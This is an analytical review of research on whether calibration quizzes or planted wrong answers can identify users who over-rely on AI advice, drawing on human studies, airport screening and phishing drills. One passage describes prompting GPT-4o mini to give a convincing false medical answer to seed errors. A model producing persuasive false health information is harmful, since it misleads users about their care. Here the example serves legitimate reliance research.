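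Accuracy is a poor stand-in for safety because, when an AI is much better than its users, people raise their accuracy by deferring to it more, even though they also follow more of its wrong advice. In the experiment, people guessed strangers' ages, so wrong guesses harmed nobody, and all wrong guesses counted the same.

In the online appendix to the journal version of the paper, Caplin and colleagues report that AI assistance raised accuracy from 70% to about 84% on pictures the AI got right, but lowered it from 53% to about 36% on pictures the AI got wrong.

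More overconfident people gained less from the AI when it was right, because they rejected more of its good advice. Each extra standard deviation of net confidence reduced the gain by 2.5 points, and this estimate is fairly secure (standard error 0.75). When the AI was wrong, the same increase in confidence reduced losses by 1.9 points, but the standard error was 1.34, so this result could easily be due to chance.

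The researchers explain this by arguing that underconfident people accept the AI's mistakes, while overconfident people ignore advice that could have corrected their own. But almost 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, which left too few underconfident people to study separately. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. For most participants, being better calibrated therefore meant being less overconfident, and the less overconfident people seem to have taken more of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

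Whether that made them safer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 100 pictures, the AI is right on about 76 and wrong on about 24. With each extra standard deviation of overconfidence, a person gets about 1.9 fewer right answers on the 76 pictures and about 0.5 more on the 24, so overconfidence lowers accuracy overall. But if accepting a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the more overconfident person is safer by these estimates. Accepting a wrong dose could easily be more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The estimate for wrong advice is so uncertain that the true threshold could be very different. If overconfidence gives no protection against wrong advice, the more overconfident person is less safe however harmful it is to accept a wrong answer.

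A score based on the absolute gap also doesn't show whether a user is overconfident or underconfident. A user of the health chatbot who is 11 points overconfident gets the same score as one who is 11 points underconfident. But the overconfident user may dismiss a correct warning about ibuprofen, while the underconfident user may accept a wrong dose despite having known the right one. They need opposite kinds of help, so an operator who runs a calibration exercise should at least record whether the gap is positive or negative.

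### The same measures in radiologists

*Management Science* has since published the paper as *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. The published version reports the same experiment and main results, according to *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, applied the same formulas to existing data on 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various findings, such as a rib fracture or fluid around the lungs. Martin kept the 15 findings that had AI predictions and compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five expert radiologists.

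The radiologists had little room to improve. They were right 90.1% of the time alone and 90.6% with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation higher improved by 0.49 points more with AI, on average (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93).

However, when Martin used calibration as the only predictor, its estimated effect was almost exactly zero. This matters because an operator of a user-profiling scheme might be tempted to score users on calibration alone. The estimate was near zero because the calibration score depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Suppose two radiologists are both 92% confident on average, but one is right 91% of the time and the other 86%. The less accurate radiologist has the larger gap between confidence and accuracy, and so the worse calibration score. Her lower accuracy also gives the AI more mistakes to correct,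 which increases her benefit from it, but her overconfidence reduces that benefit. In these data, the two effects cancelled out.

A calibration exercise would therefore have to measure ability as well, and the operator would have to compare people of similar ability.

The result for radiologists is also fragile. Martin did not preregister the analysis, meaning he did not publicly commit to a method before seeing the results. He ran 15 alternative versions, with different groups of radiologists or different ways of measuring calibration and the right answer. All the estimates were in the expected direction, but 9 were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of those versions used much smaller groups, so they were less likely to detect a small effect. The result is encouraging because the radiologists were doing a version of their own job, which is closer to high-stakes use than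 guessing ages is. But Martin did not separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so an operator can't learn from his analysis who catches the AI's mistakes.

### People who overestimate their scores

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) measured both kinds of reliance. Its 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions in batches of six. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each batch and wrong on two. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

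The table shows the results for the first batch, including relative AI reliance (switching to correct advice after a wrong first answer) and relative self-reliance (keeping a correct first answer despite wrong advice).

| First batch | Underestimated own score | Estimated correctly | Overestimated own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Agreement with the AI | 70% | 69% | 59% |
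| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI, and the overestimators' low relative AI reliance fits this. But they also did worst at keeping their right answers. People who judged themselves correctly did worse than those who underestimated themselves, which is odd if accurate self-knowledge protects people.

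Much of this pattern could come from how the researchers formed the groups. They sorted people by comparing their estimates with their actual scores, then compared the groups on those same six questions. If everyone had a 57% chance of getting each question right, about the average in the study, and guessed that they got four right, people who got five or six by luck would count as underestimators and average 86% accuracy. Those who got three or fewer would count as overestimators and average 41%. That difference is bigger than the one in the study, even though everyone in this example has the same skill and self-knowledge.

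A fairer test is whether the label from the first batch predicts behaviour in a second one. He and colleagues report second-batch results for 87 people who had misjudged their scores. Between batches, they took a four-question tutorial that explained their mistakes and showed some of the AI's. In the second batch, former underestimators got 55% right and former overestimators 51%, so most of the difference in accuracy had gone. The difference in relative self-reliance had reversed, with former underestimators at 30% and former overestimators at 52%.

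The researchers suggest that the tutorial made some underestimators overconfident or put them off the AI. That may be part of the explanation, but people selected for unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average next time, even if nothing happens in between. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare these groups with similar people who had no tutorial. Their main analysis of the tutorial instead compares the same people before and after it.

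The one difference that lasted was that the former overestimators agreed with the AI less often, in 57% of cases compared with 70%. Overestimating oneself may therefore help predict how much a person will rely on an AI, but be of little help in predicting how well they will do so. The figures for wrong advice are especially weak evidence, because the AI made only two mistakes per batch, so each person's self-reliance score rests on two questions at most.

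### Improving people's calibration

If poor calibration causes poor reliance, training people to be better calibrated should improve how they use AI. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the relationship between calibration and reliance without any training, then tested this prediction.

Their participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, including age, education and occupation. In the first experiment, 94 people made 20 predictions, stated how sure they were, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final decision. The AI was right in 15 cases. The researchers measured calibration with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sorted each person's answers into bins by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

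ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

ECE can show miscalibration that the single gap in the face-age experiment averages out. A person who is overconfident when sure and underconfident when unsure may have an overall gap of zero but a large ECE.

People with a larger ECE under-relied more (rank correlation 0.40) and also over-relied more (correlation 0.34). These are the strongest figures so far in favour of a calibration exercise, and over-reliance is the error that the health chatbot's operator worries about most.

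But Ma and colleagues didn't compare people of equal ability in this analysis, and both of their reliance measures depend on ability, as they acknowledge. They used the traditional count of over-reliance, which includes mistakes that people made before seeing the advice. A participant who is bad at guessing incomes will make more of these mistakes and is also likely to have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. The correlation could therefore arise even if calibration had no influence on how people treat advice. Each person's over-reliance score is also based on only five wrong predictions.

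In the second experiment, 241 people made predictions without AI while the researchers tried three ways of improving their calibration. One group had to consider why each prediction might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third first made 20 practice predictions, then saw the right answers and how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Considering why they might be wrong and receiving feedback both improved people's calibration, but betting didn't. Participants who had none of this help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two groups that improved did. So asking users whether they are well calibrated would not replace testing them.

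The third experiment included the AI again and had 117 participants, 57 of whom went through the feedback session first. Those 57 were better calibrated than the rest and made more accurate final decisions. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. They also under-relied on the AI less, but their over-reliance did not fall.

The researchers assigned people at random, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the correlations. But the feedback session also gave people 20 extra cases with answers, which could have taught them about incomes as well as about themselves. The second experiment gives some reason to suspect such a side effect, because all three methods made people more accurate even without AI, including betting, which did not change calibration.

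The result for over-reliance agrees with the face-age experiment, where overconfidence clearly led people to pass up good advice but had an uncertain effect on how they handled bad advice. This is possibly because knowing one's limits helps a person decide when to ask for help but doesn't help much in judging the help received. A user who correctly believes that she knows nothing about drug interactions has good reason to accept a chatbot's answer but no way to tell if it is wrong.

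### Confidence after using AI

The health chatbot's operator would measure people's calibration at sign-up, without AI, and use the score to predict what they do with the chatbot. But using the chatbot may change their confidence after the measurement.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested this with a planning task. Participants planned events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after writing each plan. In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan written by GPT-4. Those who asked for it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people saw AI advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

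Colombatto and colleagues had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who chose to see the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the AI's text thoroughly and missed key information. Some participants may therefore have felt surer of a plan that was missing a step. The researchers measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, and there is no correct rating to compare the answers with. The ratings therefore can't be used to tell whether people became worse calibrated or were more confident simply because their plans were better.

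Even a uniform rise in confidence could change how users rank on a calibration score. Suppose that without AI, one user is 8 points underconfident and another is 4 points overconfident. The second has the smaller gap and so the better score. If using the chatbot makes both 6 points more confident relative to their accuracy, the first becomes 2 points underconfident and the second 10 points overconfident, so the first now has the better score. A score that counted underconfidence as negative and overconfidence as positive would rank them in the same order with and without AI.

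Real users' confidence and accuracy are unlikely to change by the same amount for everyone. The participants in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* did better on law-school questions with AI but still overestimated their scores, so better performance doesn't necessarily close the gap between confidence and accuracy. The face-age experiment also can't show how well a calibration score measured at sign-up would apply later. Participants in the assisted group alternated between blocks of 20 pictures with and without AI. Three of the four blocks that measured their unassisted calibration came after they had first used the assistant, whereas the health chatbot would test people who had never used the chatbot.

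### What 20 questions can measure

In the face-age experiment, researchers calculated each person's calibration from 80 unassisted judgements. A quiz at sign-up would more likely have 20 questions, and with so few, luck would have a large effect on the calibration score.

The standard error is the typical distance between a person's score and their long-run accuracy that luck alone produces. For someone who is right a proportion *p* of the time on *n* questions, it is

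√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a person who is right 75% of the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 10 percentage points with 20 questions, 5 with 80 and 3 with 160. This error carries over to measured overconfidence, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. With 20 questions, the standard error is therefore almost as large as the average overconfidence of 10.6 points that Caplin and colleagues found.

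The third column of the table gives the chance that a perfectly calibrated user, who is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time in the long run, will appear at least 10 points over- or underconfident. The last column gives a rough estimate of reliability, the expected correlation between people's net confidence on two equally hard sets of questions.

| Questions | Standard error of accuracy | Chance that a perfectly calibrated user looks 10 or more points off | Estimated reliability of net confidence |
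|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 points | 44% | 0.55 |
| 80 | 4.8 points | 5% | 0.83 |
| 160 | 3.4 points | under 1% | 0.91 |

The reliability estimates start from the face-age results. If net confidence follows a bell curve with an average of 10.6 points, and almost 80% of people are above zero, its standard deviation must be about 13 points. Luck over 80 pictures would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. That leaves about 12 points for real differences between people, because the two parts combine as squares. With 20 pictures, luck would contribute almost as much as the real differences do.

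These figures are probably optimistic for a score taken in March and used in June, because they allow only for luck in the questions. People's confidence may also vary with tiredness, mood or recent experience. Caplin et al., He et al. and Ma et al. each tested people in a single sitting, so their results don't show how stable calibration is over months.

On a short exercise, the absolute gap also makes well-calibrated people look worse than they are, because luck can push net confidence up or down but can't push an absolute gap below zero. Over 20 questions, the perfectly calibrated user in the table would have an average absolute gap of about 8 points. Binning makes the problem worse. If the 20 answers fall evenly into five confidence bins between 50% and 100%, each bin contains only four answers, and a perfectly calibrated person would have an average ECE of about 16 points. An operator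 who compared that figure with the ideal of zero would wrongly conclude that the person needed protection.

Discrimination, meaning whether a person is surer when right than when wrong, is even harder to measure. A person can have a perfect calibration score and a perfect ECE without it. An exercise could measure discrimination with the AUC, which compares confidence on right answers with confidence on wrong ones, but 20 questions might produce 15 right answers and only 5 wrong ones. For a person whose true AUC is 0.70, a standard approximation then gives a standard error of about 0.13, so a single exercise could plausibly give an AUC anywhere from about 0.45, no better than guessing, to 0.95. With 80 questions in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.06.

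### How hard the questions are

A longer exercise doesn't help if the questions have the wrong difficulty. Suppose a user is 75% sure of every answer. They will look underconfident by 10 points on easy questions, where they get 85% right, and overconfident by 15 points on hard ones, where they get 60% right. Psychologists call this general tendency the hard–easy effect. People adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a question, but usually not enough.

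The face-age experiment gives a rough idea of how much a quiz's difficulty can affect measured overconfidence. Without AI, participants got 70% right on the pictures the AI had judged correctly and 53% right on those it had misjudged. If they were about equally confident on both sets, a quiz made from the harder pictures would have made the same people look 17 percentage points more overconfident than one made from the easier pictures.

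The 10.6-point figure also depends on the pictures, which Caplin and colleagues chose using two pilots of 100 people each. In the second, they removed pictures that more than 90% or fewer than 20% of people got right. In the first, they also removed pictures on which too many people felt almost certain. This selection suited an experiment, which needs room for people to improve and to disagree with the AI, but it makes 10.6 points a poor norm for other subjects. An operator would need to pilot the questions and keep the difficulty constant when replacing old ones. If the June quiz were 5 points harder than the March quiz and people were just as confident, they would seem 5 points more overconfident.

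The exercise also has to measure ability, since calibration alone predicted nothing for the radiologists. Ability may be harder to measure than calibration. Caplin and colleagues checked how measurement error affected their results by repeatedly splitting the 80 unassisted pictures into two sets and using each to correct for the noise in the other. With this correction, the estimated link between ability and later accuracy nearly tripled, which suggests that even 80 pictures measured ability quite poorly. People differed only modestly in how well they could guess ages, so a measurement error of about 5 points was large by comparison. The estimated benefit of calibration rose from 1.35 to 1.84 points per standard deviation but became less precise.

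More questions would reduce the noise, but they take time. People needed about 25 minutes for the 160 faces, so 80 would take about 12. The logic questions took at least a minute each, so 80 would take well over an hour. Eighty questions about medicines would probably take between 12 minutes and an hour or more, and few people who want to ask about ibuprofen would answer that many first.

Sorting people by calibration would bring only a small benefit if the face-age results carried over. Suppose the operator gave everyone 80 questions and split people of equal ability into a better-calibrated half and a worse-calibrated half. The two halves would differ by about 1.6 standard deviations in calibration on average, and so by about 2 percentage points in how much the AI improved their accuracy. With 20 questions, the difference would be smaller.

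## Can a few deliberately wrong answers show who over-relies?

A calibration exercise measures how well people judge their own answers, so the health chatbot's operator has to assume that they judge the chatbot's answers equally well. Seeded errors avoid that assumption by testing directly whether people rely on the chatbot when it is wrong. The operator also knows that the answers it planted are wrong, whereas in ordinary use it often doesn't know which answers are.

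Seeded errors test whether users reject wrong advice, but not whether they accept correct advice. A user who rejects everything the chatbot says will catch every error. A handful of errors is also a very small sample. Someone who accepts 30% of wrong answers has a 49% chance of catching both errors in a two-error test. To be 95% confident that a user accepts fewer than one wrong answer in ten, the operator would have to see that user catch 29 in a row.

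### Sick aliens and bad prescriptions

Two seeded errors might still be enough to sort people roughly. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* by asking online volunteers to treat sick aliens. In each logic puzzle, participants saw an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to choose one medicine. Some puzzles also had a second-best medicine, which treated fewer symptoms and earned half marks. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could, with a clock showing a suggested time of one minute for each.

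On some puzzles, a simulated AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. The advice came either before participants answered or afterwards, when they could still change their minds. Normally the AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted accepting a second-best or wrong recommendation as over-reliance.

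The first experiment had 147 participants. During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle, starting with the third, was a "probe", a puzzle with deliberately wrong advice. Probes were either easy or hard, and the advice appeared either before or after the participant's first answer. Each participant received only one of these four kinds and didn't know which puzzles were probes. The researchers ranked everyone by over-reliance rate, called the upper half "overreliers", and checked how well the probes predicted who was in that half.

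People reached the second probe after about six minutes, and their responses to the two probes predicted which half they belonged to with 92% accuracy. Adding their response times, personality scores and general tendency to follow the AI didn't improve the prediction. Easy probes worked better than hard ones. The researchers had expected this because careful people are also likely to accept wrong advice on a hard puzzle, so accepting it is weak evidence of over-reliance.

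### How much of the 92% is prediction?

Half of the participants were over-reliers by definition, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. An over-relier was anyone who accepted more bad advice than the typical participant, so even in a very careful group, half the people would get the label. As with self-ratings, the operator can't tell from a ranking whether anyone is safe enough.

A bigger problem is that the probes were part of the outcome they were used to predict. Swaroop and colleagues write in their introduction that the probes predicted over-reliance on later puzzles, but according to their methods section, they based the over-reliance label on all the puzzles in the first half of the session, including the probes.

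By a rough calculation, the first two probes would predict the label about 66% of the time even if everyone had the same 50% chance of accepting each piece of bad advice, because those probes also count toward the label. Judging by the timings in the paper, a typical participant answered about 14 puzzles in the first ten minutes, three of them probes. If the AI gave advice on two-thirds of the other 11, and 40% of that advice was second-best or wrong, the participant had about three more chances to over-rely. The first two probes would then be two of the six cases that decided the label.

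The reported 92% is well above that, so the probes probably picked up real differences between people. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the figure covers all 147 participants or only the 37 or so who had the best kind of probe. If it covers only those 37, the margin of error would run from about 79% to 97%. The researchers also don't report testing their formula on new people, and a formula usually does slightly worse on people it wasn't fitted to.

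The same team had already run a cleaner test of whether over-reliance lasts. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used the same alien puzzles without probes and counted how often people accepted the AI's ordinary mistakes. They divided people into over-reliers and others twice, once for each half of the session, and tested whether the first label predicted the second. It did, in all three groups they examined. They report a test statistic, χ², instead of the share of people who kept their label, but for two equal halves the share is roughly

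(1 + √(χ² ÷ number of people)) ÷ 2

For 130 people working without a timer, χ² was 19.6, which implies that 69% kept their label. The same calculation gives 67% and 71% for the other two groups, compared with 50% by chance. The forecast used ten minutes of behaviour and predicted only the next ten minutes of the same task.

The prediction could also fail when conditions changed. In one of the two experiments, people worked in four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without a timer. Their behaviour in the first shift predicted their behaviour in the other three if the first shift was timed, but there was no detectable link if it was untimed. The untimed-first analysis included only 41 people, so it could have missed a weak link. But the researchers also saw people change how they worked after experiencing the timer, and keep working that way once it was gone. Someone who takes the health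 chatbot's test at leisure may therefore behave differently when they later have a feverish child to care for.

Swaroop and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that over-reliance depends on the task and the day, and that a system should estimate it again whenever someone starts a new task. This may be good advice for software that watches a person work through hundreds of similar decisions, but it is a poor basis for a test at sign-up.

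### Personality and effort

If over-reliance were a lasting trait, a personality questionnaire might detect it without any seeded errors. The results so far are weak and vary between experiments. In the first 2025 experiment, over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking hard) and on openness. In the second, with 526 people, neither difference was statistically significant, but over-reliers were more agreeable and less neurotic. In the earlier study, none of the traits was significantly related to over-reliance.

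A questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider opinions other than one's own, looks more promising. The researchers added it in the second experiment, and over-reliers scored clearly lower on it. Given the results for need for cognition and openness, somebody should repeat the experiment before an operator relies on this finding.

Over-reliers in both 2025 experiments also said afterwards that they had put in less effort and felt they had less choice about doing the task. This suggests that the probes partly measured how much people cared about the task, which paid $7 and involved curing imaginary aliens. Someone who put little effort into it might still read advice about their own heart medicine carefully.

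### What happened when the assistance changed

In the second experiment, the researchers used two easy probes to classify each of the 526 participants as an over-relier or not, then randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of assistance for the rest of the session. The first kind was matched to the person's group. Over-reliers saw the AI's advice at the start of a puzzle when the AI was certain and got no advice when it was uncertain. The others nearly always saw the advice first, but on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, they had to answer before seeing it. The second kind gave each group the assistance meant for the other. The third always showed the advice first, and the fourth randomly varied whether advice came before the participant's answer, after it or not at all.

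The table gives participants' average score minus the AI's, in percentage points.

| Assistance after the probes | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person's group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Meant for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the matched assistance than with any of the alternatives. The four conditions did not differ significantly for the other participants, or for all participants together (*p* = .11).

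The gain for over-reliers depended on how the researchers had programmed the AI. It was uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, so the matched assistance hid every wrong answer from this group. In real models, uncertainty is a much less reliable sign of error. GPT-3.5's internal probabilities, for instance, were a useful but far from perfect guide to its mistakes.

Hiding the wrong answers also did not harm the careful group. The "others" who received the over-reliers' version of the assistance scored +8, compared with +5 for those who received their own group's version. They also answered in about 40 seconds instead of 51 and found the AI more helpful. On these figures, giving everyone the over-reliers' version would have worked at least as well as sorting people first.

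In the second half of the session, people in the careful group also accepted wrong advice more often with the assistance matched to them (41% of the time) than with the random mix (18%). All of them had avoided the over-relier label on the probes, and the researchers had assigned the assistance at random, so the assistance is the likely cause of the difference.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the random mix taught people to check the AI's suggestions before accepting them. With the matched assistance, some people learned to do this, but others came to ignore the AI or follow it blindly. In the first experiment, everyone had ten minutes of the random mix before the assistance changed, and careful people then accepted wrong advice only about 22% of the time, whatever they received next. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If it holds up, it's a problem for the health chatbot's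 operator, because users who catch the seeded errors get fuller answers with fewer warnings, and after a few weeks of those they may be less careful than they were when they passed the test.

### Reliance drills at work

Instead of relying on one early test, an organisation could plant errors in the AI advice its staff receive in their everyday work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes "reliance drills", in which the organisation secretly alters the advice and checks whether staff notice. The proposal has five steps.

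1. Decide what kind of mistake to plant. It should be hard enough to miss that it reveals something, but serious enough to matter.
2. Assess the risk, and decide whether to run the drill during real work or in a training environment.
3. Run the drill.
4. Check for harm, including any effect on morale, and explain the drill to the people involved.
5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to training or to changes in how the organisation works.

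Deliberately wrong answers are easy to produce. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to give a false answer and make it convincing, then asked it which heart disorder goes with a particular heart sound. It named the wrong disorder and added a plausible explanation. Without the instruction, it usually answers the question correctly.

The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send that draft, the system would block it and flag the doctor as possibly over-reliant. Doctors could suspend the drills when an email was urgent.

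Hunter and colleagues raise several doubts about their own idea. A drill during an emergency could hurt someone, and in some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, they would never run one outside a training environment. Staff may become anxious if their employer could be tricking them at any moment. Some may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. Others may switch to an AI tool that their employer doesn't monitor, so the organisation would know less about their reliance than before.

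The risk of harm is greater with a public chatbot. A doctor's draft has to pass through a system that can stop it, but a chatbot user can take a wrong dose without any such check. The operator would have to correct the planted error before the user could act on it, or plant errors only in a test that users know is a test. But users who know they are being tested look for mistakes in a way they may not at home.

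Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. This definition excludes someone who accepts a wrong dose because they didn't know the right one, though they would be in just as much danger. To apply the definition strictly, an organisation would need to know how each person performs without AI.

The paper is a proposal and reports no trial, but it sketches one in which at least 150 medical students would answer exam questions with or without AI, and some would go through a drill. That trial would show whether drills reduce over-reliance, but not whether the people who fail a drill are the ones who later miss real errors, which a user-profiling scheme depends on. The best place to look for evidence on that question is outside AI, in two industries that have been planting false threats for years.

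### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport security officers search X-ray images of luggage for weapons they almost never see. To keep them alert, many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the officer presses a button to report a threat, the system reveals whether it was one of the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that the practice is mandatory in many countries. Employers also use the results to identify officers who detect too few threats, and European rules require extra training for officers who score below a threshold.

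An early study found the scores more consistent for officers checking hold luggage than for those checking cabin bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared officers' scores on odd and even days. Among 333 officers checking cabin bags, the correlation was 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven months. Among 74 officers checking hold luggage, it was 0.70 for one month and 0.94 for sixteen.

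The officers who checked cabin bags caught nearly all the fakes, so their detection rates differed little. The hold-luggage images were harder. They were also complete pictures of packed bags, so a given bomb always appeared in the same place among the same objects, whereas the cabin system inserted fakes at random into images of passengers' bags. The cabin fakes worked badly because they were too easy, while the hard probes in the alien experiment did so because careful people fell for them too. An operator has to seed errors that some users catch and others miss, and replace them as users improve.

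Twenty years later, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers over four years at a European airport (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). In the earlier years, an officer needed to see roughly 100 fakes for the score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which the researchers treat as the minimum for a first impression. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 fakes, depending on the period. Officers needed to see more in later years, when they caught over 90% of the fakes. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the stored images.

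The researchers also confirmed that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability grows with the number of fakes. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula also works for shorter tests. If 100 fakes give a reliability of 0.7, 20 give about 0.32 and two give about 0.04. Two probes probably reveal more about people in the alien experiment, whose habits seem to have differed far more than those of trained officers. But sorting professionals would probably take many more than a few seeded errors. If one draft in a thousand were altered, a doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day, 230 days a year, would see 11 or 12 altered drafts a year and take almost nine years to reach 100.

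Buser and colleagues also checked the scores against something close to a real threat. The airport regularly ran covert tests in which people went through security with actual prohibited items, such as knives and bombs. Officers found the item in 79% of these tests. After the researchers allowed for the type of item and the difficulty of the test, each standard deviation increase in an officer's score on the fakes was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. If an average officer finds 79% of items, an officer one standard deviation above average would find about 85%, and one the same distance below would find about 72%.

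This is the best evidence so far that scores on seeded errors correlate with catching real ones. But the scores were based on an average of more than 1,000 fakes per officer. They also included fakes from both the six months before each covert test and the six months after it, so the study doesn't strictly show that a score predicts later performance. Buser and colleagues mention an earlier study by Mitroff and others, which found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

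Even a valid score can mislead an operator who takes the percentage literally. Someone who catches 90% of seeded errors will probably catch fewer than 90% of the chatbot's own. The airport officers caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, partly because some of the fakes looked artificial. People are also more likely to miss targets that rarely appear, which is partly why the airport inserted fakes into about 3% of bags. A sign-up test in which a quarter of the answers are wrong would make users alert, and they may become less careful once wrong answers are rare.

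Hofer and Schwaninger found another weakness, which applies to any test made up only of errors. The share of threats that officers catch depends on how readily they raise the alarm, as well as on their eyesight and skill. Individual officers checking cabin bags raised the alarm on anywhere from 0% to 19% of ordinary bags. Some of those alarms were for real prohibited items, but much of the variation must reflect how cautious the officers were.

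Researchers can separate skill from caution with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which takes account of both hits and false alarms:

*d′* = *z*(share of threats caught) − *z*(share of harmless bags stopped)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one officer catches 90% of threats but stops 20% of harmless bags, and another catches 80% and stops only 5%. The first scores higher on fakes, but the second is better at telling threats from harmless objects, with a *d′* of 2.5 against 2.1. To calculate *d′* for chatbot users, the operator would have to record their responses to right answers as well as to planted wrong ones.

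### Simulated phishing emails

The other precedent is simulated phishing, which Hunter and colleagues suggest as a business model for reliance drills. Many employers send their staff fake emails that imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Employees who click the link usually land on a page of advice.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The share who clicked depended heavily on the email, from 1.8% for a message about their Outlook password to 30.8% for one about a change in holiday policy. About 98% of employees passed the Outlook test, so you can learn almost nothing about an employee from a pass.

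Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once and 3.5% at least four times. Given the click rates, if everyone had been equally susceptible to each email, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once but only about 1% at least four times. So there does seem to be a group who click repeatedly, although some of them may simply read more of their email. Ho and colleagues also cite work by Gordon and others, in which employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years went on failing more often than their colleagues, even after intensive training.

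A long record of failures therefore predicts more failures, but a single pass is much less informative. Ho and colleagues conclude that avoiding one fake email does not strongly predict what a person will do with later ones. About 90% of employees passed in the first month, and many of them clicked on a fake email in the next seven months.

The results are also discouraging for the last step of a reliance drill, correcting the people it catches. Employees in the training groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often on average than those who saw an error page instead of advice. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. The research that Ho and colleagues review is divided on morale. Some employees who volunteered for interviews liked the exercises, but other studies found stress and weariness with constant warnings.

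None of this shows whether the scores predict who falls for a real attack, because Ho and colleagues used clicks on further simulated emails as their outcome. They also didn't count the genuine messages that employees ignored out of suspicion, so an employee who never clicked a link in any email would have had a perfect record even if they left real work undone.

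## Does calibration on general items carry over to high-stakes work?

Airports test their officers with fake bombs in the kind of luggage they search every day. The health chatbot's operator would prefer a calibration exercise on general items like history, geography and everyday science, because such questions are easy to write and nobody disputes the answers. But the operator wants to know how people handle advice about medicines. The score is useful only if calibration carries over from one subject to another, holds up on hard cases (where mistakes do the most harm), and leads people to use AI advice well in those cases.

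Psychologists have studied for decades whether calibration in one subject carries over to another. Medical researchers have measured doctors' confidence on hard cases, mostly without AI. Other researchers have given professionals wrong AI advice but mostly haven't measured their calibration.

### From one subject to another

Some people may be confident about everything, and some may be good at discrimination in every subject, meaning that they are surer when right than when wrong. The evidence for these two traits differs.

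West and Stanovich (1997), in *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence*, gave 123 college students a knowledge test and a motor-skill game, and had them predict how well they would do. The students were overconfident on both. Their confidence depended considerably on the task, but students who kept overestimating themselves in the game after seeing their results were also more overconfident about their knowledge.

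Bornstein and Zickafoose compared general knowledge with eyewitness memory. Like the chatbot's operator, they reasoned that if the link between confidence and accuracy held across subjects, one could test people where the answers are known and use the results to estimate how they would do elsewhere. Overconfidence, calibration and discrimination were all positively correlated between the two subjects, and a second experiment gave the same result. However, the operator needs a large correlation, and a positive correlation can be small.

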